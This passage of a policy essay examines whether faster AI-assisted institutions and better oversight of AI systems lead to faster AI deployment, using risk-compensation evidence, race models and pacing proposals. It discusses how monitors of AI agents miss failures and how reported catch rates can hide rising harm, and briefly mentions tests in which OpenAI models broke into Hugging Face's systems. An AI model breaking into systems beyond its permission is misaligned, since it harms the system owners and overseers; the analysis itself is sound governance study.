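Delay has these benefits only if people use it. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes slowness that is part of democracy's design from slowness that is a symptom of its malfunction. Many of the delays in US rulemaking look like the second kind, such as drafts that sit idle while staff do other work and comment periods in which nobody comments. An agency could remove much of that waiting without silencing anybody. But impatience with these delays could spread to the useful ones. According to *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* in Engelsberg Ideas, parliamentary scrutiny and judicial review begin to look like obstacles in a culture that prizes speed.

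### What delay costs

People also suffer while an institution deliberates. IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* defends the time that democracy takes, but says that a sluggish response to a pandemic or climate change would be a crime. Common Good's *Governing for Results, Not Process* proposes giving American officials more personal responsibility and less red tape, so that they could issue infrastructure permits in two years instead of ten.

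Suppose the hospital rule would prevent 20 injuries a month, so another year of deliberation would allow 240 injuries. Suppose also that a rushed rule might contain a flaw that halves its benefit for three years, which would allow 360. If the extra year would certainly remove the flaw, waiting is worthwhile only if the rushed rule has more than a two-thirds chance of containing it (240/360). For many safety rules, then, acting early and correcting later would do less harm. Waiting is easier to justify for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as granting a surveillance power that lets a government identify its critics.

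Delay also affects people unequally. A company that profits from having no rule gains from each month of consultation and can pay lawyers to prolong it. Injured patients can't wait as easily. Anyone who defends a slow procedure because it gives weaker groups time to organise should check who has used that time.

The theory behind the case for slowness is also contestable. In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Saward (2015) replies to Scheuerman and others that speed has no general relationship with a state's ability to steer events. Governments can regulate some fast-moving investment decisions but struggle with slow developments such as population ageing and global warming. Saward treats tempo as something people can design, and notes that a mayor may promise urgent action in public while consulting carefully behind the scenes. Officials may therefore deliberate for more or less time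 than announcements of AI-written rules in 20 minutes suggest.

His approach suggests speeding up some stages and slowing down others. If AI cuts five months from drafting, an agency could extend the comment period by two months and still finish three months sooner.

A state can lose legitimacy by controlling too much or by doing too little. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that very capable AI could push societies towards a despotic state, through better surveillance and control, or towards an absent one that loses legitimacy to private actors with more powerful AI. They are writing about systems more general than today's, but an agency that takes four years to respond to an obvious danger already gives people a reason to turn to someone else.

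### Questions for an agency that has become faster

1. How often did the analysis change the decision? An agency that never departs from its first preference has probably used AI to write justifications.

2. Do the rules do what officials predicted? The agency should compare its forecasts with the results, and with the results of rules it made before it had the tools.

3. Do reviewers still find mistakes? Planting a few errors in drafts each month would show whether attention declines as people get used to the model.

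4. Did the people who lost have time to make their best argument, and did they get an answer to it? Someone outside the agency should pick a sample of objections and look for the replies.

5. Would the agency's critics trust the same system in the hands of a government they feared? If they wouldn't, they should be able to name the limit on its use that is missing.

6. Where did the saved time go? It may have gone into hearing from more people and checking more evidence, or into issuing more rules with the same number of staff.

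## Whether better oversight leads to faster deployment

A company that gets better at catching its AI systems' failures can keep deploying them as before and cause less harm, or it can deploy more of them. Economists and psychologists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. For example, a developer that would let an unmonitored AI agent work on only a hundred customers' computers might let a monitored one work on a thousand. Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, where researchers have argued about it for 50 years.

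### What happened when cars became safer

In the 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman studied accident data from 1947 to 1972 and concluded in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found signs that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

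Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the theory behind this result. Peltzman assumed that drivers trade safety for what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safety device makes speed less likely to kill the driver, so drivers go faster, though the theory doesn't predict how much faster.

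Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in car occupant deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the federal standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. He also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of the shift Peltzman described. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that questions the whole concept of risk compensation, calls Peltzman's results erroneous.

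The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's in his theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that people compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. A safety device would then have no lasting effect on accidents unless it changed how much risk people wanted to take. The usual example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. This suggests that people relax as they get used to a new danger, but it doesn't suggest that they would undo a permanent improvement. Critics also complain that Wilde never explained how to measure the risk people are willing to accept, which makes the theory hard to test.

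The strongest evidence for complete compensation comes from a study of taxis in Munich. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. They recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that taxis with the new brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply and kept less accurately to their lanes. Random assignment makes it unlikely that reckless drivers had chosen the cars with better brakes. But a single taxi fleet may have too few accidents to reveal a modest benefit, so the study is better evidence against a large reduction than against a small one.

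Safety gains can be offset even when no one becomes more reckless. In a US study of two-vehicle crashes on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the cars following them couldn't stop as quickly.

Seat belts fit Wilde's theory less well. Evans and Graham studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, in line with engineers' predictions. They therefore rejected risk homeostasis. But they also found an 8.7% rise in pedestrian deaths in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else. If 800 of every 1,000 people killed on the roads were car occupants and 200 were pedestrians, these changes would mean 64 fewer occupant deaths and about 17 more pedestrian deaths, offsetting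 roughly a quarter of the benefit.

Other seat-belt studies differ on the size of the offset. Garbacz found no significant effect of belt laws on total US deaths in 1987. Researchers who analysed the same British injury figures reached different conclusions about pedestrians and cyclists, depending on how they adjusted for exposure to traffic. These studies make partial compensation plausible, but they don't support a general rule that people restore the old level of risk.

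*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* suggests that the effect depends partly on whether people notice the safety measure. Drivers tend to go faster with better brakes but not with a shatterproof windscreen, which they don't notice. AI monitoring is more like brakes, because the company deciding whether to deploy a model usually knows about the monitoring and has an opinion of how well it works.

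### The break-even point

Suppose a company has 100 deployments of an AI system, and each produces five dangerous failures a year. If oversight misses 20% of those 500 failures, 100 of them do harm. In general:

harm = deployments × failures per deployment × share missed × damage per missed failure

New monitoring then cuts the missed share to 10%. The table shows what happens if the company also deploys more.

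| Deployments | Dangerous failures | Failures missed | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50 | None |
| 150 | 750 | 75 | Half |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 | All |
| 300 | 1,500 | 150 | Twice the gain |

Compensation is partial if harm stays below its original level, full if harm returns to that level, and more than full if harm exceeds it. The break-even point, as a multiple of the original deployment, is the old missed share divided by the new one. Here it is two, so tripling deployment raises harm to 1.5 times its original level. If the company also switches to a more capable model whose failures do 1.5 times as much damage, the break-even point falls to 1.33 times the original deployment.

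A company's own figures could hide the increase. The old monitoring caught 400 failures, and the new monitoring catches 1,350 across 300 deployments. The company could truthfully say it was catching more failures, and a larger share of them, even though 50% more were getting through.

But a simple before-and-after comparison can also overstate how much growth monitoring caused, because some of it might have happened anyway. If the company would have doubled its deployments without the new monitoring, missed failures would have risen to 200. With monitoring and 300 deployments, there are 150, which is more than at the start but 25% fewer than without monitoring.

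### Choosing performance over safety

A model by Robert Trager and colleagues explains why AI developers might turn safety research into more powerful systems. Readers can try different settings in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the reasoning. In the model, competing developers each choose a combination of safety and performance. A developer that accepts a higher risk of disaster gets a more capable system if no disaster happens. Safety research makes every level of performance safer, so a developer could build the system it had already planned at lower risk, but competition pushes it to build a more powerful and riskier one.

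The example assumes that every developer learns of the safety research. The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. A developer already at the boundary can't trade added safety for more performance, so better safety always reduces its risk. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, because they are already at the boundary. Developers that hold back for safety have room to speed up, so a small advance in safety may achieve nothing.

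A safety advance can raise the total risk in the model. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it would require the advance to carry over to every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule to decide who wins the race. It also notes that the model leaves out how safety advances might encourage research that moves the boundary itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper on rivalry between states, finds that compensation can weaken or reverse the effect of safety measures when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

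Compensation can happen without a rival, too. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that chooses how much capability, *C*, to deploy, given an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If there is no catastrophe, the developer values the outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The developer maximises the product of these two expressions, so when *S* is greater than *k* it chooses

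*C* = *S* − *k*, which makes the chance of survival e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

Let *k* be 1. If *S* is also 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. If *S* is 2, it deploys one unit of capability and the chance of survival falls to 61%. If *S* is 4, it deploys three units and the chance falls to 47%. Safety work lowers the chance of survival here because it leads the developer to deploy capability it would otherwise have held back. Similarly, nobody would die in plane crashes if planes were so dangerous that nobody flew.

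The result assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. If capability beyond three units had no value, the chance of survival would rise to 69% at *S* = 8 and 90% at *S* = 30. According to the post, this U-shaped pattern is likely to be typical, with early safety work encouraging use and later work making that use safer.

A reader of the post objected that AI companies might not be holding back at all, in which case safety work could not lead them to hold back less. The author agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model suggests that at least one company is now holding back to some degree.

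Faster development isn't always more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. The threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above it. If both firms keep level with the threshold, doubling *g* doubles their speed without adding any risk. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant above the threshold, both firms earn more by keeping level than by racing forever if

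yearly risk of disaster when racing > (1 − *g*) × yearly growth in profits when both race

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, the risk has to exceed 5% a year before a firm does better by holding back. If *g* is 0.8, the risk has to exceed only 2%. Faster safety progress can therefore encourage restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race, because each firm may keep racing if it expects the other to. Both firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is, whereas a real company may overestimate its own safeguards.

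Some reckless behaviour may have little to do with how safe people feel. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk. If companies behave like the players, a company that is falling behind will cut corners whether or not oversight improves.

### Releases that followed new safeguards

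A company that releases a model after adding a safeguard may have done so because of the safeguard, or it may have planned the release anyway. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This training makes models more reliable, so it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is plausible, but the post offers no evidence about what companies would have released without this training.

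Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required these protections for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was one. The safeguards probably allowed an earlier release, because Anthropic would otherwise have had to wait under its policy, but they saved it no time compared with a company that had no such policy.

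OpenAI changed its safety policy in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI released a model sooner under that clause, it would be because a rival's oversight was weak, not because OpenAI's had improved.

The US government may well have lifted its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models because the company agreed to work on standards for future models. But lifting the restrictions only restored access that customers had before, and standards for future models couldn't have reduced the share of failures that oversight missed in those two models.

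Anthropic's delay of a model in November could be just as hard to interpret, because the effect of any new safeguards depends on what the company would have done without them. If Anthropic releases the model with new safeguards, critics could say the safeguards sped up the release because the company would otherwise have waited longer, while Anthropic could say the safeguards slowed the release because the model would otherwise have come out on schedule.

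The link between oversight and deployment is clearer when it is written down in advance. Utah, for example, required a set number of prescription renewals to be reviewed before an AI could work without a physician checking each one. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants for the most powerful AI models would set a similar condition.

Under such a rule, a better test could lead to more releases without any risk compensation. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test that misclassifies 20% of each group, safe and dangerous, lets through 72 safe models and 2 dangerous ones. If the error rate falls to 10%, it lets through 81 safe models and 1 dangerous one, so total releases rise from 74 to 82.

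### Replacing steps in drug approval

Amodei proposed in June 2026 that AI simulation and analysis replace some of the slow experiments in drug approval. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need fewer animal tests. It might also choose doses more accurately, or build a comparison group from data so that a trial needs fewer patients. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept these methods, so that they can adopt each one as soon as it works.

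If regulators did this, better assessment would lead to faster approval by design. But it is still a proposal, with no results to examine, and much depends on how regulators carry it out. A simulation that detects toxicity at least as well as animal tests would save time without lowering the standard. Amodei also suggests "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval", because he expects AI to produce many treatments that work very well. Approving a drug on weaker evidence because AI helped design it would lower the standard, even if most such drugs turned out to be good.

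Suppose 100 drug candidates reach a regulator each year and 10 have a serious hidden danger. If current tests miss 20% of the dangerous ones, two reach patients. If AI triples the number of candidates and halves the percentage of dangerous ones that tests miss, three dangerous drugs reach patients each year instead of two. But the number of safe drugs rises from 90 to 270, so patients get twice as many safe drugs for every dangerous one.

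Regulators would need good evidence that the missed share had halved. They could run simulations alongside the existing tests for a few years and compare both with what happened to patients. Even then, they would learn little about drugs that the simulation cleared but the animal tests rejected, because those drugs would never reach patients.

Peltzman argued for faster drug approval before he studied cars. In 1973, he examined a 1962 law that required the FDA to approve claims about a drug's effectiveness before companies could sell it. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he argued that the cost of delaying new drugs far outweighed the law's benefits. Oversight does real harm when patients die waiting for a drug. Its benefits are harder to count because nobody can identify the patients whom a rejected drug would have harmed.

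### When more deployment is worth the risk

Faster AI deployment can be worth some added harm, just as a driver with better brakes may sensibly trade some safety for an earlier arrival. In the earlier monitoring example, suppose each deployment is worth $10 million a year and each missed failure costs $2 million. With 100 deployments and the old monitoring, the net benefit is $800 million. With 300 deployments and the new monitoring, it is $2.7 billion, although harm is 50% higher. A government that wanted to keep harm at its old level would allow only 200 deployments with the new monitoring, for a net benefit of $1.8 billion.

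Regulation can also improve both safety and performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. But suitable standards for both can make it safer and perform better than it would without regulation, because each company can count on the other to do its part.

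The trade is harder to defend when the people who bear the risk don't share the benefits. A patient who takes a new drug risks its side effects in the hope of getting better, but Hugging Face gained nothing from the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and pedestrians gain nothing from faster cars. A company's willingness to take a risk is therefore weak evidence that the risk is worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the forces behind racing into impatience, risks that fall on others, and the contest to win. The last two can both make speed benefit a developer when society as a whole loses. The dollar calculation also no longer works if one failure could cause a catastrophe that ends the benefits of every deployment.

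### Measuring the response

A company could repeat the Munich experiment with its own staff. It might randomly divide 60 teams that use AI agents into three groups of 20. The first group would keep the old monitoring, the second would get better monitoring without knowing it, and the third would get the same improvement and know about it. The company would tell all the teams beforehand that monitoring might vary.

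Over the next six months, the company would record how many tasks each team gave its agents, what the agents could access, and how many failures got through. If the first group had 100 missed failures, the second 50 and the third 70, the monitoring would have prevented 50 failures when behaviour stayed the same. Compensation would have offset 20 of those 50, or 40% of the gain. The monitoring data would not include the failures it missed, so outside reviewers would have to estimate their number by examining a random sample of the agents' work.

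A company makes too few decisions about releasing major models to randomise those decisions. It could instead publish its release plans before it tests a new safeguard. For example, it might commit to a March release if the safeguard misses less than 10% of the failures that testers plant, and to a delay if it misses more. A March release after a bad result would show that the safeguard was not the reason for going ahead. After a good result, the advance plan would be better evidence that the safeguard led to the release than an explanation written later, especially if the company had kept to such plans when results were bad.

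Regulators would also need regular figures on deployment and harm from companies that had not adopted the safeguard. If those companies expanded just as fast, the safeguard probably didn't cause much of the growth.

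## Whether faster institutions become a reason for faster AI

Better safeguards can tempt a company to take more risk, and a government that responds quickly to AI is a safeguard too. If agencies start dealing with new AI systems in weeks, people may feel less need to hold those systems back. Written out as an argument, the circularity worry looks like this:

1. AI may advance as fast as institutions can adapt to it.
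2. Institutions that use AI adapt faster, at least by the measures they publish.
3. So AI may advance faster.
4. But the institutions' judgment and legitimacy have not improved.

Acting on this argument leads to more powerful AI without better decisions about it. The more powerful AI then makes institutions faster again, which becomes another reason to speed up AI.

AI also speeds up its own development more directly, by doing research inside AI companies. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Using AI to speed up government can also lead to faster AI, but only if somebody accepts the faster government as a reason for it.

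### How the circle could run away

The following model shows what would happen if a government applied the argument mechanically. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

Let *C* be the level of AI capability that the government permits, starting at 1. It lets *C* grow at the rate at which institutions adapt, and that rate rises with *C* because the institutions use AI:

d(ln *C*)/d*t* = *rC*^*β*

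The left side is the proportional growth rate of *C*. On the right, *r* is the initial adaptation speed, and *β* is how strongly AI capability speeds up institutions. If *β* is 0.2, doubling capability makes institutions about 15% faster, and a 32-fold increase makes them twice as fast.

If *β* is 0, AI doesn't help institutions and *C* grows steadily. If *β* is above 0, the solution is

*C* = (1 − *βrt*)^(−1/*β*)

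and *C* becomes infinite after 1/(*βr*) years. With *r* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, that takes five years.

| Years | AI doesn't help (*β* = 0) | AI helps (*β* = 0.2) | AI helps, but at most 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 98 | 97 |
| 4 | 55 | 3,125 | 1,070 |
| 5 | 148 | No limit | 11,800 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, of course. "No limit" means that the rule would permit anything a company could build.

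The last column adds the stages that AI can't shorten. In the hypothetical 36-month rule discussed earlier, queues and legal waiting periods take 15 months, so even instant analysis and drafting would make the agency only 2.4 times as fast. Institutions reach that ceiling after about three years, which stops the runaway, but permitted capability then still grows 11-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold at the start. The ceiling also holds only if the government measures how long the whole process takes. If it measures only drafting time, which AI can cut to minutes, there is hardly any ceiling.

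Nobody has measured *β*, and the result depends heavily on it. The runaway takes 20 years if *β* is 0.05 but only two if it is 0.5. The model also leaves out the quality of decisions, but it shows how much time people have to make them. After four years without a ceiling, institutions are adapting five times as fast as at the start, so anyone who wants to object to a step has a fifth of the time to do so.

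### What the calls for pacing depend on

Many people would agree that AI should advance no faster than institutions can adapt. The circular argument depends on the further claim that AI may always advance that fast, which doesn't follow. A society with quick institutions could still refuse to build a model whose misuse nobody could undo.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, comes close to treating faster institutions as a reason for faster AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. By that description, an agency that copes better would give AI companies more room to go faster. But his condition depends on more than agencies, because resilience also includes things like how quickly companies repair vulnerable software.

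In late July 2026, employees of US frontier AI companies used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 employees signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but left open when to use it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level arrives, which also leaves open the reason for doing so.

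Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress offer the hopeful version of the circular argument. They think good preparation might let society manage the risks of automated AI research while capabilities advance faster than they do today.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He also expected pacing to give the public more time to deliberate, but he treated that as a benefit of going slower, not as a condition for going faster again.

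On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit independent evaluators, and wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Under the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

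Better AI-assisted safety work would relax that threshold by design. It could also end the delay to Anthropic's next model. The company has moved that model's main training run from November to January at the earliest. It will wait longer if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

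The waiting period is different because good safety research wouldn't shorten it. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and exempts safety and security work from it.

Amodei's thresholds could produce the same circle, with safety research in place of government. A company uses AI to do more safety work, cites that work as grounds to train a more capable model, and then uses the new model to do even more safety work. This is good if the work makes AI safer, but outsiders may see only how much work was done. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. That count doesn't show how many issues remain, which would be about 2,000 if the search caught 90% of them and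 about 18,000 if it caught half.

Two critics press this point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and where safety work ends and capability work begins. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. Westover's worry and the circularity worry both arise because a procedure can become faster and busier without becoming more reliable.

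### What people would have to believe

AI can make drafting and comment sorting much faster, but the finished rule may arrive only a little sooner because of the bottlenecks calculated earlier. Someone arguing for faster AI would naturally quote the speedup in drafting.

Nobody has compared the rules agencies make with AI to the ones they made without it, so we don't know whether their judgment has improved. There is some polling on legitimacy. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. A majority can be wrong about the right pace, but few people would support a government letting AI speed up because its agencies had become more efficient.

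### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some people favour pacing because they want more AI. Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) under the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying about the value of not rushing.

Leicht argues that if AI advances so fast that it alarms politicians, they may respond with a crackdown, and in the worst case something close to nationalisation. A moderate limit now could prevent that and leave the industry freer over the long run. Leicht therefore thinks pacing could be decent "accelerationist" policy.

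The case is plausible, and it could unite people who disagree about nearly everything else. But they would want different things once the danger of a crackdown had passed. Supporters who wanted time for safety research would ask what the research had found, while those who wanted to protect the industry could accept any sign that politicians had calmed down, including a faster regulator, even if it regulated poorly. A coalition that agrees to slow down should therefore agree in advance on what would justify speeding up.

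### Governments' answers so far

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to tie the pace of AI to how well institutions adapt. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance. The White House did set up an incident hotline with China, and its Accord on Super Intelligence backed something like Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei welcomed both steps.

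Congress may go further after November's elections. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which he considers possible. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

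If a president already wants AI to go as fast as possible, faster agencies don't change his mind. The circular argument for faster AI is more likely to sway people who would otherwise support a limit, such as a senator who worries about AI but hears that regulators now have it under control.

### Replies to the worry

If adaptation has really improved, letting AI advance faster may be correct, just as better monitoring can justify more deployment. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes any link between adaptation and pace. But a single improvement justifies only a single increase in pace, not a standing rule that AI may speed up whenever institutions do.

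Institutions also need to speed up even if nobody ever allows AI to go faster, because they are already behind. Leicht points out that software defenders, too, may still be struggling with a model like Mythos when an open version appears. Even if frontier research stopped, institutions would still have to catch up, because companies would keep finding uses for existing models. An agency that refused AI tools to deny the industry an argument would stay slow while AI advanced for other reasons. It would do better to use the tools, bearing in mind Forethought's warnings about hasty adoption, and reject the conclusion that faster rulemaking justifies faster AI.

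A third reply is that competition sets the pace, so what institutions can handle hardly matters. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Even if all the companies think a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint promise to slow down could break US antitrust law, which may treat it as competitors restricting output. The government's decision therefore matters more, since companies may need its permission to slow down together.

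Foreign rivals are harder to bind, but the pace of Chinese developers depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The estimate is rough, and a long American pause could still erase the lead.

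Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection depends on rival countries and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

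### Ways to break the circle

A government could let AI advance only while serious incidents stayed below a set level and new rules had the effects officials had predicted. Drafting rules faster would then not let companies advance AI faster unless it led to less harm.

But outcomes arrive late, sometimes too late to help. For rare disasters, Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. A rule that punishes bad results also gives companies a reason not to run the tests that would reveal them. Outcomes are therefore a reasonable guide for common, reversible harms, such as errors in prescription renewals, but a poor one for catastrophes.

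The pace could instead follow the slowest stage that people have to carry out themselves. Developers might be allowed to cross a new capability threshold only after a public comment period, a hearing and a vote on what happened at the previous threshold. In the model above, this sets *β* to zero, because AI can't shorten the stage that sets the pace. An agency could still use AI in every other stage.

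Such a rule would give AI companies a reason to attack the slow stage. It would also let an opponent of AI block progress by leaving a file unprocessed. The law should therefore count only stages in which people deliberate, and give each a minimum length and a deadline.

Amodei's waiting period also has a fixed length, but it constrains AI development less than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both calculations use models from the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown, so they aren't independent.

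Another option is to set a legal limit on AI development that only a reasoned decision about the risks of AI could change. Faster agencies would be welcome, but they would not automatically change the limit. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on computing power for capability research would work like this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Leicht warns that companies could fairly easily get around limits on inputs, so auditors would have to check how they used their computers.

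*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, the company can do more safety research without changing the dates of new capabilities if it takes the computing power from the customers' share. In one simulation, this reduced the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed baseline of 75% to 51%, and in another from 25% to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, so the simulations illustrate the choice but don't estimate how dangerous AI is. Gan also finds little disadvantage in fixing the shares early, unless safety work advances capability too. AI-assisted safety research might well do that, which is a reason to check what a company counts as safety work.

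A separate decision about the limit can still go wrong. When the limit came up for review, lobbyists could cite the agency's speed as a reason to loosen it, and legislators could believe them. But the lobbyists would have to argue this in public, to people who could ask whether the agency's decisions had improved.

### Pausing first

The last option is to stop AI capability from rising while people use the AI they already have to decide what comes next. Forethought sketched one version in a work-in-progress note. The United States would commit in advance to a one-month pause in frontier AI development. The pause would start when a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, decided that an AI-driven explosion in technology was beginning.

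During that month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, space resources and protecting democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, although the United States would probably keep the final say. Forethought compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter American officials largely wrote.

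The main attraction is the timing. AI would be good enough to help the delegates think, and the danger would be obvious enough to get leaders' attention, but no country would yet have overwhelming power. Because AI would not advance in the meantime, faster deliberation couldn't allow more capable AI until the delegates had made a decision.

Forethought acknowledges that the leading country might not want to stop, but argues that a pause would lower the risk that rivals steal its models or attack it first. The treaties might lack force, though delegates could include ways to enforce them, such as joint control of later development. The plan works only if the explosion takes months rather than days and the leader is more than a month ahead. A reader of the note also warned that the panel might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that governments might wait for one that never came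 and neglect dangers that grew gradually.

A month is also very short. The US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and a single Paperwork Reduction Act notice requires a 60-day comment period. AI could help delegates compare drafts overnight, but it couldn't give their parliaments or publics time to object. Forethought suggests that most of the drafting could happen beforehand and delegates could extend the convention. Without an extension, the convention would probably produce only draft agreements, written by a small group with advice from AI companies' models.

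Others want a far longer pause. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause together for a couple of years while they build safeguards, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, which describes the required cooperation as hard to imagine. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. A longer pause leaves more time for hearings and ratification, but it is harder to enforce and delays more of AI's benefits.

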